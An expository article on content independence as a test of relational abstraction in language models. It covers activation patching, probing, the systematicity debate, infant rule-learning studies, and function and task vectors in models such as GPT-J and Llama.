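# Content independence as a test of relational abstraction in language model circuits

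## Applying a relation and recalling a familiar pair

Relational abstraction is the ability to represent a relation, such as "is the capital of", and apply it in a way that does not depend on which items it links. Researchers disagree about how far large language models have this ability. These models acquire their abilities mostly in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. That writing already contains the answers to many questions that look like tests of reasoning. A model may therefore answer correctly by applying a relation or by familiarity-based retrieval, which uses associations learned in pretraining between particular items, or between items and a task. One proposed way to tell the two apart is to look inside the model for content independence, meaning a mechanism that works the same way whatever the items are.

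A capable model continues the prompt "France is to Paris as Japan is to" with "Tokyo". A second prompt, from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), uses short sequences of word fragments picked at random from a model's vocabulary. Its first line is "iac ilege iac", its second is "ptest yi ptest", and its last stops after "ks ixe". The right continuation is "ks", because every line follows the pattern ABA. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, solved 95% of such problems with two examples in the prompt.

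Each prompt contains a relation, the roles that make it up, and the fillers that occupy those roles. In the first prompt, the roles are country and capital, and the fillers are France, Paris, Japan and Tokyo. In the second, the relation is that the first and third items are the same, the roles are A and B, and the fillers are the fragments.

The answer "Tokyo" fits both explanations equally well. The model may infer from "France is to Paris" that the second item is the capital of the first, represent that relation separately from France and Paris, and apply it to Japan. Or "Japan" and "Tokyo" may occur together so often in pretraining text that "Japan", in a prompt that already mentions one capital, is enough to make "Tokyo" the most likely continuation. Trying Italy or Egypt instead does not help much, since those pairs are familiar too. Even a model that applies the relation perfectly has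 to recall the name Tokyo, because the prompt does not supply it. Both explanations therefore involve some recall, but they differ on whether the model also represents the relation separately from the pairs. The ABA prompt does not require this recall because its answer already appears in the text, and Yang and colleagues argue that random tokens leave no learned associations to rely on.

### Pairs, tasks and procedures

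A model that answers "Tokyo" by familiarity may be using stored pairs or a stored task. Stored pairs are separate links, such as one between France and Paris and another between Japan and Tokyo, with nothing in common between them. A stored task is a routine learned in pretraining, such as naming capitals, and the example in the prompt only identifies which routine to run. The routine is general to a degree, since it works for every country, but a model that had only stored tasks would fail on a relation it had not seen in pretraining. A general procedure instead takes the relation from the examples or from a definition and applies it to any fillers.

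An experimenter can try to distinguish applying a relation from recalling a familiar pair by changing the fillers, the relation, or the facts. New fillers could include an invented country whose capital is given earlier in the prompt. The new relation could be currencies instead of capitals, or one invented for the experiment. To change the facts, the prompt could state that Japan has moved its capital to Osaka.

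| What the model has | New fillers | New relation | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | Right for pairs common in pretraining, wrong for invented ones | The filler's strongest associate, unless the model has also stored the other pair | Tokyo |
| A stored task | Right wherever the task and its stored facts reach, obscure countries included | Right for relations that pretraining made into tasks, such as currencies; wrong for made-up ones | Tokyo, if the task's last step looks the capital up in memory |
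| A general procedure | Right for any fillers, provided the prompt supplies the facts | Right once examples or a definition fix the relation | Osaka |

These are predictions for pure cases, and a real model may well contain all three. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. A model that outputs "Tokyo" when the prompt has moved the capital to Osaka may have no general procedure, or it may have one whose result is overridden by a very strong association. Success on "iac ilege iac" is strong evidence against stored pairs, but it doesn't establish a general procedure. Pretraining text is full of repeated patterns, and the two examples might simply identify a stored task such as "repeat the first item". This ambiguity is the main reason to examine the computation that produces the answers as well as the answers themselves.

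### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "iac" and "ilege". Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts, so a token can carry associations from pretraining before the model processes the prompt.

From then on the model keeps a running list of numbers, or vector, at each position in the text. This is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update, with some rescaling steps left out, as

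h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Attn and MLP are the layer's two blocks, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after the attention block has made its addition. Since everything enters by addition, the final state is the embedding plus the contributions of all the blocks, and a researcher can remove or replace one contribution at a time. At the end the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the continuation.

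The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query at the position it is writing to, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. How closely the query matches a position's key determines that position's weight, and the head adds the weighted values to the residual stream. The information a head uses to choose positions can therefore differ from the information it moves. The MLP block works on each position separately, and Barez and colleagues associate it with transforming features and retrieving facts. This suggests that, for the capital-city prompt, attention heads bring over the relation from the example and MLPs do much of the lookup from Japan to Tokyo, though this needs testing.

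In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. One well-studied mechanism behind it is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) treats as a major source of in-context learning in general. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. This depends on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it, so that B's position also contains information about A. When A recurs, the induction head finds that position and copies its token, B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A start out with no information in common.

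An induction head can repeat a pair of tokens that never occurred together in pretraining, but in this simple form it cannot solve the ABA problem. Yang and colleagues put a caret between the items, so the last token before the gap is a caret. The earlier carets precede "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", but never "ks". A head that attends to earlier carets and copies the tokens after them would therefore not copy the correct answer, "ks". Another part of the model has to encode the position of "ks" in its line.

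The two heads in the induction mechanism form a small circuit, meaning a set of model components that together carry out an identified computation.

### Patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by intervening on it. In activation patching, they copy an internal activation from one prompt's run into another's and measure the effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, which is a filler. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country locates components that deal with the requested attribute, which is closer to the relation. Patching does not detect a component that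 does the same thing on both prompts, however important it is.

Yang and colleagues chose their prompts so as to separate a token from its role:

- The ABA prompt has the lines "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe". The answer is "ks".
- The ABB prompt has the lines "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks". The answer is again "ks".

The answer is "ks" in both prompts, but it fills role A in the ABA prompt and role B in the ABB prompt. The experiment runs the model on the ABB prompt and saves the activations. It then runs the model on the ABA prompt, replacing the activation at one component and position with the saved one, and compares the logits of "ks" and "ixe" with those from an unpatched ABA run. If the component carries the identity of the answer, the patch should change nothing, because the answer is the same in both prompts. If it carries the role of the next item,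 the patched model should predict the filler of role B, which is "ixe" in the ABA prompt.

Here is an illustration with invented logits for two hypothetical attention heads:

| Run on the ABA prompt | Logit of "ks" | Logit of "ixe" | "ixe" minus "ks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 14.0 | 9.0 | −5.0 |
| Head X patched | 11.0 | 12.5 | +1.5 |
| Head Y patched | 14.0 | 9.2 | −4.8 |

Yang and colleagues score a head by subtracting the value in the last column before patching from the value after patching. Head X scores 1.5 − (−5.0) = 6.5, and patching it changes the model's answer to "ixe". Head Y scores 0.2. In this made-up case, head X carries information about the role or the rule. Head Y may carry the token, or it may have no part in the task. Distinguishing these possibilities requires another pair of prompts that keeps the rule and swaps the last two tokens, so that the correct answer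 changes but its role does not.

A single flip proves little. Yang and colleagues averaged over 200 prompts in the role experiment, but the result still covers only prompts of the kind tested. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching results don't establish anything about behaviour outside the chosen distribution of prompts. This limit is important here because a claim that a mechanism works for any filler always includes fillers no one has tested.

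The direction of a patch also matters. Suppose one prompt elicits the behaviour and a corrupted version does not. Copying activations from the intact run into the corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the intact activations are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one of them has no effect, but restoring either would bring the behaviour back.

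Ablation is a cruder method than patching. The researcher replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. This removes everything the activation carried, including information unrelated to the relation, whereas a well-chosen patch alters only what differs between two prompts. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because models sometimes have backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. For such reasons, circuits tend to be partial descriptions. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance. Even if a circuit looks free of content, stored pairs may therefore still contribute from outside it.

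Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give these methods a common theory in *Causal Abstraction*. A researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "the role of the next item", and matches each variable to part of the network. The researcher then sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input, patches in the matching activations from that input, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. Geiger and colleagues warn that without a check like this, an interpretation can become a "just-so" story with no connection to what the model does.

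### Decoding and similarity

Other methods read activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the prompt from the model's activations, such as whether the prompt asks for a capital or a currency. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable from the activations. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar activations are across prompts, without training a classifier. For example, suppose the tokens "ks" and "ixe" each appear in role A and in role B. The two role A cases will have similar activations if activations group by role, whereas the two "ks" cases will if they group by token.

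A successful probe shows that information distinguishing the relations is present, but not that the model uses the relation. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, mentions a common belief to the contrary, that a simple linear probe reveals features the original model uses. Prompts about capitals and prompts about currencies contain different words, so a classifier might tell them apart from traces of "Paris" and "euro" without the model having computed any relation. Testing the probe on new fillers would address this problem, but it would not show that later layers use the information.

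Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated the gap with older and simpler networks than transformers. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present with 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better on the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses. Accuracy fell to about 60% when the researchers started from random word embeddings instead of pretrained ones, so much of the information came from the pretrained embeddings. Likewise, if embeddings already link "Japan" to "Tokyo", a probe could recover the link whether or not the model uses it to complete the analogy.

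A probe can rely on features that have little effect on a model's output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and removing random features flipped it in 1%. A probe can also fail to detect information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer activations influenced the answer although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relation.

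## The argument for content independence

Interventions and probes can help researchers find a mechanism that treats all fillers alike, but whether such a mechanism amounts to relational abstraction is a theoretical question. The usual arguments about it come from an older debate over whether neural networks could model human thought.

### Systematicity and binding

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of their day could not form representations built from reusable parts. Their main evidence was systematicity, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book might well understand only one of them, because each entry can be learned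 without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference by structure. Both sentences consist of the same words in the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, so anyone who knows the words and the pattern can understand both. If each sentence were a single unit with no parts, understanding one would not help with the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks worked by association. On this view, the chance that one idea calls up another depends on how often the two have occurred together, regardless of the ideas' internal structure. Familiarity-based retrieval in a language model is a modern version of this. Fodor and Pylyshyn also dismissed as a "trick" any system that stores every pair of inputs and outputs, since this becomes impractical for tasks that need a lot of memory.

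One proposal was to give a network a separate feature for each combination of an item and a role, such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that "John-agent" is then no more related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle". A network could therefore represent John as loving someone but be unable to represent him as being loved. To avoid this, a system needs one representation of John, another of the role, and a way to bind them by recording that John currently has that role.

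The psychologists John Hummel and Keith Holyoak built a network of this kind, called LISA, in the 1990s. It has separate units for roles and fillers and binds them by timing. When it represents "John loves the girl", the units for the lover role fire in step with those for John, and at a different moment the units for the loved role fire in step with those for the girl. The same units can represent "the girl loves John" if the timing changes.

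Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already replied that structure could not be the real point of disagreement, because many connectionists were trying to build structured representations into networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several such models and says it is generally unclear whether they meet the challenge. This is partly because Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to accept a network as an implementation of a symbol system, so a network that succeeded by keeping roles and fillers apart could count in their favour.

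Systematicity is weaker than content independence because it concerns only new arrangements of items the system already knows. A system could handle "John" and "the girl" in every arrangement and still fail on a name it had never encountered.

### Marcus and the infant experiment

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made unfamiliar items central to the debate. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that human thought includes operations over variables, which are placeholders that can take any value. Anyone who understands y = x + 2 can apply it to a number they have never added 2 to. In the terms used here, a role is a variable and its filler is the variable's current value.

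Marcus illustrated the problem for networks with a copying task. The network learns to reproduce even binary numbers, such as 1010 and 0100, whose last digit is always 0. People who see these examples and are then given 1111 usually answer 1111, but a standard network outputs 1110. Training adjusts the connections to each output unit separately, and the correct value of the last unit was always 0. What the network learned about copying the other digits does not carry over to that unit.

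In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues tested seven-month-old infants for this kind of generalisation. Each infant listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech. Some heard ABA strings such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB strings such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The test strings, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", contained only new syllables. A loudspeaker beside a flashing light repeated each test string, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked towards the light. In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the pattern differed from the one they had heard earlier.

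| Patterns compared | Same pattern as before | Different pattern | Infants who looked longer at the different pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with speech sounds controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB, with speech sounds controlled | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Learning which syllable tends to follow which could not produce these results, because the infants had never heard the test syllables during training. A less obvious explanation is that infants learned a sequence of sounds, since "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" both go from a voiced consonant to an unvoiced one and back. The second experiment used syllables for which no such sequence could help. Infants might also have noticed only that ABB strings contain an immediate repetition and ABA strings do not, which is also less obvious, so the third experiment compared AAB with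 ABB, which both contain one. Marcus and his colleagues acknowledged that an infant who listened only to the last two syllables could still tell these patterns apart, but they thought that infants who listened this way would have failed an earlier experiment by other researchers.

Marcus and his colleagues also simulated a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and predicts the next, and found that it could not tell the two kinds of test string apart. Connectionists responded with networks that could do so. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to report whether each syllable matched the one before. Marcus answered that the training signal came from an outside teacher that already applied a same-or-different rule, and that the infants had no such teacher. Michiro Negishi's network represented speech sounds as continuous quantities. Marcus replied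 that a unit that can take a range of values and treats them all alike is itself a variable. James McClelland and David Plaut pointed out that a network's generalisation depends on how it represents its inputs, and that nobody knew how infants represent syllables. Marcus had controlled for speech sounds, but no control can cover every feature that two syllables might share.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the infant result. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories with the original recordings. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds when the pattern was the same and 6.60 seconds when it differed. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. In the preprint *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025) report on 839 infants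 aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. They also found no effect, and 30 of their 31 samples showed no evidence of rule learning when analysed alone.

These failures don't prove that infants can't learn such rules. The infants in the Dutch replication heard synthetic English syllables, which may have been strange to them, and Visser and colleagues used new recordings and let procedures vary between laboratories. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, caution that larger samples alone cannot resolve some limitations of infant methods. An earlier meta-analysis of more than 60 experiments found an overall effect, although Geambașu and colleagues note that it also found signs of publication bias. On balance, the 1999 result is no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds learn abstract rules from two minutes of speech.

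Researchers can still use the design on language models, because its logic does not depend on what infants do. Yang and colleagues cite the 1999 study as a precedent for their own ABA and ABB task. The doubt about infants does weaken one possible reason to consider the task important, which is that it measures an ability humans have almost from birth.

### From success to variables

The argument that links success on new fillers to abstraction has two premises and a conclusion:

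1. Stored associations cover only familiar content.
2. Success on unfamiliar content therefore needs something else.
3. That something else is an operation over variables.

No model could store a separate association for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose the six different tokens in an ABA prompt with two complete lines and one incomplete one. But an association can attach to part of a prompt, or even to a single feature of a token. In the first infant experiment, it could have attached to voicing, which new syllables share with old ones. The trained embeddings of random tokens may also share features. An association can also attach to the layout of the text, as in a stored task such as "repeat the first item", which applies even to tokens the model has never seen together. We can therefore rely on the premise only for associations between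 particular items.

If a test requires the relation and stored associations between items do not cover a case, success on that case must have another source. In the first two infant experiments, infants could have distinguished ABB from ABA strings just by detecting an immediate repetition. A model that has narrowed its answer to the two fillers in the last line would be right half the time by guessing. Llama-3.1 70B did far better than that, but a model could also answer an ABA prompt by copying the item two places back, without representing what makes that item the right one.

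The step from "something else" to "an operation over variables" depends on what the second phrase means. On a weak reading, it covers any process that gives the right result whatever the values are, so the conclusion adds almost nothing to the observation that the system succeeds on many fillers. On a strong reading, it describes a mechanism. According to Yang and colleagues, such a mechanism would represent a variable the same way whatever its value, and the variable would act as a pointer to content stored elsewhere. Success on new fillers does not show that a model has either property.

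In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) centre their argument on this gap between behaviour and mechanism. Taylor Webb co-wrote both this paper and the one by Yang and colleagues. Griffiths and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps by which the system reaches or approximates that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. If someone's reasoning agrees with formal logic, logic may be the right description of the problem they are solving, while a quite different process in their head closely approximates it.

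According to Griffiths and colleagues, researchers once inferred that the human mind uses symbols because people combine known parts in new ways, produce an open-ended range of new thoughts, and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do all three to a considerable degree, so these behaviours no longer establish that people use a symbolic algorithm. Likewise, a language model's success on ABA strings is not enough to show that it contains symbols. However, training may have produced symbols in the model even if none were built in.

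Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbolic behaviour supports an explanation at the computational level, since the networks learn from language, computer code and mathematics, and approximating those symbolic systems partly explains their behaviour. For the algorithm itself, they describe a range of possibilities, from a network that implements a traditional symbol system to one that works so differently that describing it in terms of symbols explains nothing. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, and they call for a better account of when one kind of system implements another. A definition of content independence that covers only behaviour cannot provide this account, so it must also cover what happens inside the model.

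### Behaviour, representation and cause

Let x be a prompt and f(x) the model's most probable answer. Let p be a renaming, which replaces each filler with another one everywhere it occurs. Different fillers must receive different replacements, and everything else in the prompt stays the same. A model's behaviour is content-independent if

f(p(x)) = p(f(x)).

Renaming the fillers renames the answer and changes nothing else. For example, the ABA prompt with the lines "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe" has the answer "ks". If its six fragments are replaced so that the lines become "mor tul mor", "ven osk ven" and "dal prin", the answer should become "dal".

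Renaming the items cannot turn ABA into ABB, because equal items stay equal and different items stay different. Renaming therefore preserves exactly the information that defines the pattern, which is why content independence suits relations of sameness and difference well.

A model can meet the condition to a greater or lesser degree. If it answers 95% of random prompts correctly, and the renamed prompts are also a random sample, then it answers both the original and the renamed prompt correctly in at least 90% of pairs. The other pairs may fail because of noise or because the fillers' associations interfere. People's reasoning also varies with subject matter, so perfect agreement may be too strict a standard for abstraction.

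Correct behaviour could still come from separate mechanisms for different groups of fillers. The condition on representation addresses this by requiring that r(p(x)) = r(x), or in practice that the two are very similar, where r(x) is the activation, at some component and position, that supposedly encodes the relation. A component with the same activation on every prompt would meet this trivially, so r must also differ between relations. Testing this in the example requires a third prompt, with the ABB lines "mor tul tul", "ven osk osk" and "dal prin", for which the answer is "prin". If r encodes the pattern, it should have similar values on the original and renamed ABA prompts, which share no fragments, and a different value on the ABB prompt, even though that prompt has the same fragments as the renamed ABA prompt.

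Requiring content independence excludes the fused features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. A model with one feature for "ks in role A" and an unrelated one for "dal in role A" might answer both ABA prompts correctly, but would have no shared code for the role.

Since a model may contain a code that it never uses, the third condition is causal. Moving the code into a prompt with other fillers should make the model apply the relation there. The researcher copies r from the ABB prompt, whose answer is "prin", into the original ABA prompt, whose answer is "ks". The patched answer shows what the activation carried:

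| Answer after the patch | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "ixe" | The activation carried the pattern or the role. The model applied it to the fillers already in the prompt. |
| "prin" | The activation carried the token that answered the other prompt. |
| "ks" | The activation made no difference, or another component compensated for it. |

The two prompts in the role experiment by Yang and colleagues contain the same fragments, so patching between them does not test whether the code works on fillers that were absent from its source prompt.

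A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, if a strong association overrides the result on some prompts, the behavioural condition fails even though the code for the relation is intact. A component can also be content-independent without representing a relation between roles. Griffiths and colleagues describe the copying done by induction heads as largely content-independent. They also note that a known circuit for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" breaks down when the syntax changes slightly. Renaming the people would not reveal this weakness, because it changes only the names.

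### Relations that rest on world knowledge

Unlike the ABA prompt, the capital-city prompt requires the model to recall a fact about the world, and replacing the words does not change that fact. If "Japan" becomes "Peru" and "Tokyo" becomes "Oslo", the behavioural condition requires the answer "Oslo", which is wrong because the capital of Peru is Lima.

A model that meets the condition for every renaming can only answer with a filler that the prompt already contains. To see why, let p swap "Tokyo" and "Lima" and leave every other word alone. Neither word occurs in the prompt about France and Japan, so p(x) is the same prompt as x, and the model still answers "Tokyo". But p(f(x)) is "Lima", so the two sides of the equation differ even though the model's answer is correct. The same argument works for any filler that is missing from the prompt.

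A test that allows only renamings that respect the facts can accept a model that lacks the relation. For example, France and Paris could become Italy and Rome, while Japan and Tokyo become Egypt and Cairo. A model that applies the relation answers "Cairo", but so does a model that has merely stored the pair Egypt and Cairo. Allowing all renamings creates a different problem, because the test then rejects a model that has the relation.

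An experimenter can avoid the difficulty by inventing countries and stating their capitals in the prompt, so that any renaming of the invented names is fair. But this changes the task, because the model now has to find a fact in the text rather than recall one.

The alternative is to separate two steps, in which the model first identifies the relation r from the example "France is to Paris" and then looks up the item that stands in that relation to Japan. Content independence is a reasonable requirement for the first step, because r should be the same whether the example is France and Paris or Italy and Rome. The requirement makes no sense for the lookup, which has to return different capitals for Japan and Peru. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar distinction within language. They wrote that systematicity is a property of mastering syntax but not vocabulary, which is learned item by item,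 as if from a phrase book. Someone can learn what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. Capitals are like vocabulary in this respect, because someone can know one country's capital without knowing another's.

The two steps need separate tests because the final answer depends on both. Suppose a model completes "France is to Paris as Australia is to" with "Sydney". It may have identified the capital relation but recalled the wrong city, produced the city most strongly associated with Australia, or correctly applied the largest-city relation, which also fits France and Paris. Asking the model directly for the capital of Australia tests the lookup. Adding an example such as Turkey and Ankara, where the capital is not the largest city, helps specify which relation is meant.

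The causal condition still applies to the identification step. A researcher can take the activation that supposedly encodes the relation r from "Italy is to Rome as Egypt is to" and copy it into "France is to the euro as Japan is to", which the model would otherwise complete with "the yen". If the answer changes to "Tokyo", the activation carried the relation and the model used it to look up a new fact. A change to "Cairo" would mean that the activation carried the first prompt's answer. "Tokyo" would be good evidence against separate stored pairs, but it would not rule out a stored task, because r might be only a label for the routine of naming capitals.

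## Circuits found on capitals, antonyms and other familiar relations

In 2023, several groups ran experiments similar to the patch from Egypt's capital to Japan's currency. They took a vector from a model's run on one set of prompts and inserted it into the model's run on a different prompt, where the model often performed the task from the first set. Nearly all the relations they tested were common in pretraining text: countries and capitals, words and their opposites, verbs and their past tenses. Much of the later research on relations inside language models builds on these results.

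### Function vectors and task vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it many prompts that listed pairs of opposites and ended with a new word, and averaged the residual stream at the last position. Then they added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a single word with no examples. GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24% of the time.

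To find a stronger vector, they searched for the attention heads responsible:

1. Run the model on correct prompts for a task and record each head's average output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that "France" may come with "Tokyo", and run the model on these.
3. During the second run, replace one head's output with its average from the first, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
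4. Average the rise over all prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest values.

The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the heads h in A,

where A is the set of selected heads and ā(h, t) is the average output of head h on correct prompts for t. The set A is the same for every task, so only the averages differ. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

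The researchers built more than 40 tasks and focused on six: giving a word's opposite, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, forming the past tense, and forming the plural. They added each vector at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks.

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
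|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | No examples | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | Shuffled answers | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its existing performance the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vector and no examples was 46% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2 70B.

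The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capital-city vector it wrote "you think of Amsterdam". In sentences that began 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55%.

In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reported a similar result by a different method. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and recorded the whole residual stream at the last arrow after an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and inserted the recorded vector at the arrow in the same layer. The vector cannot contain the answer for corn, because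 corn was absent from the first run. The second run contains no examples, so the examples can affect the answer only through the vector. Hendel and colleagues write the proposed division as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)),

where T is the model's ordinary output, S is the set of examples, x is the query, A(S) is the task vector and f is the rest of the computation. (Here A is a procedure that produces a vector, and has nothing to do with the set of heads above.) Across 18 tasks and seven models, the divided computation kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in view. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%.

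Hendel and colleagues also paired the vector from one task with examples from another. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from converting letters to upper case, the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time. When the examples showed past tenses but the vector came from forming "-ing" verbs, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector mostly determined the output, even though the model could still attend to the examples.

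Both results fit the two-step account of the capital-city prompt, in which the model first identifies a relation and then looks up an answer. Todd and colleagues say that a function vector triggers a procedure rather than performing it. Adding the vector in late layers has almost no effect, which suggests that earlier layers carry out the procedure. They also prove that the antonym vector cannot be a fixed step from each word to its answer. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave "small", and adding v to "small" gave "big", then adding v twice would lead back to the start, so 2v = 0 and v = 0, and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. Since one function vector does produce opposites in both directions, the layers after the vector is added must process it together with the word in some more complex way.

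### A relation or a kind of answer

A function vector might specify a relation, or it might only make a certain kind of answer more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the capital-city vector into vocabulary scores, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". If "France" already makes "Paris" likely by association, raising the scores of all capitals could be enough to put "Paris" first. The model would then answer correctly without representing how a country is related to its capital.

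Todd and colleagues tested how much of the effect the words explain. For each task they built one new vector that gave the same probabilities as the original for the top 100 words, and another that did so for the entire vocabulary. They then used each in place of the original. GPT-J's accuracy with no examples was as follows.

| Task | Original vector | Match on the top 100 words | Match on the whole vocabulary |
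|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, a vector that raised the right words did almost nothing, which makes sense because the opposites of common words are just other common words, not a recognisable class. For capitals, matching 100 words recovered most of the original accuracy, but the result varied widely between runs and, oddly, got worse when more words were matched. Capitals are therefore a poor choice for showing that a vector encodes more than the type of answer, and antonyms are a better one.

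Todd and colleagues obtained more direct evidence of separable parts by adding and subtracting function vectors. They took the vector for naming the capital of the first item in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model should then answer "Paris", the capital of the last item. GPT-J did this correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the combined task. The same arithmetic reached only 7% for the opposite of the last item and 6% for its French translation, compared with 45% from ten examples of the translation task. Choosing an item and transforming it therefore seem to be separate operations in some cases, but the method is unreliable.

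### Vector addition

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines the lookup step. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a single vector, and researchers had found that adding the same vector to the vectors of many countries could lead to their capitals. Merullo and colleagues looked for something similar in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They converted the residual stream into vocabulary scores after every layer to see how the model's prediction developed. On a prompt asking for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards.

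The MLP block in layer 19 caused the switch by adding a vector to the residual stream. Adding the same vector to a residual stream that represented "China" changed the prediction to "Beijing". As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose Poland is at (1, 2), Warsaw at (4, 3), China at (0, 5) and Beijing at (3, 6). Adding (3, 1) leads from each country to its capital. The added vector contains nothing about Poland or China, so it is independent of the filler. But it works only because training placed the four names in the right positions, and the model stores the facts in that placement.

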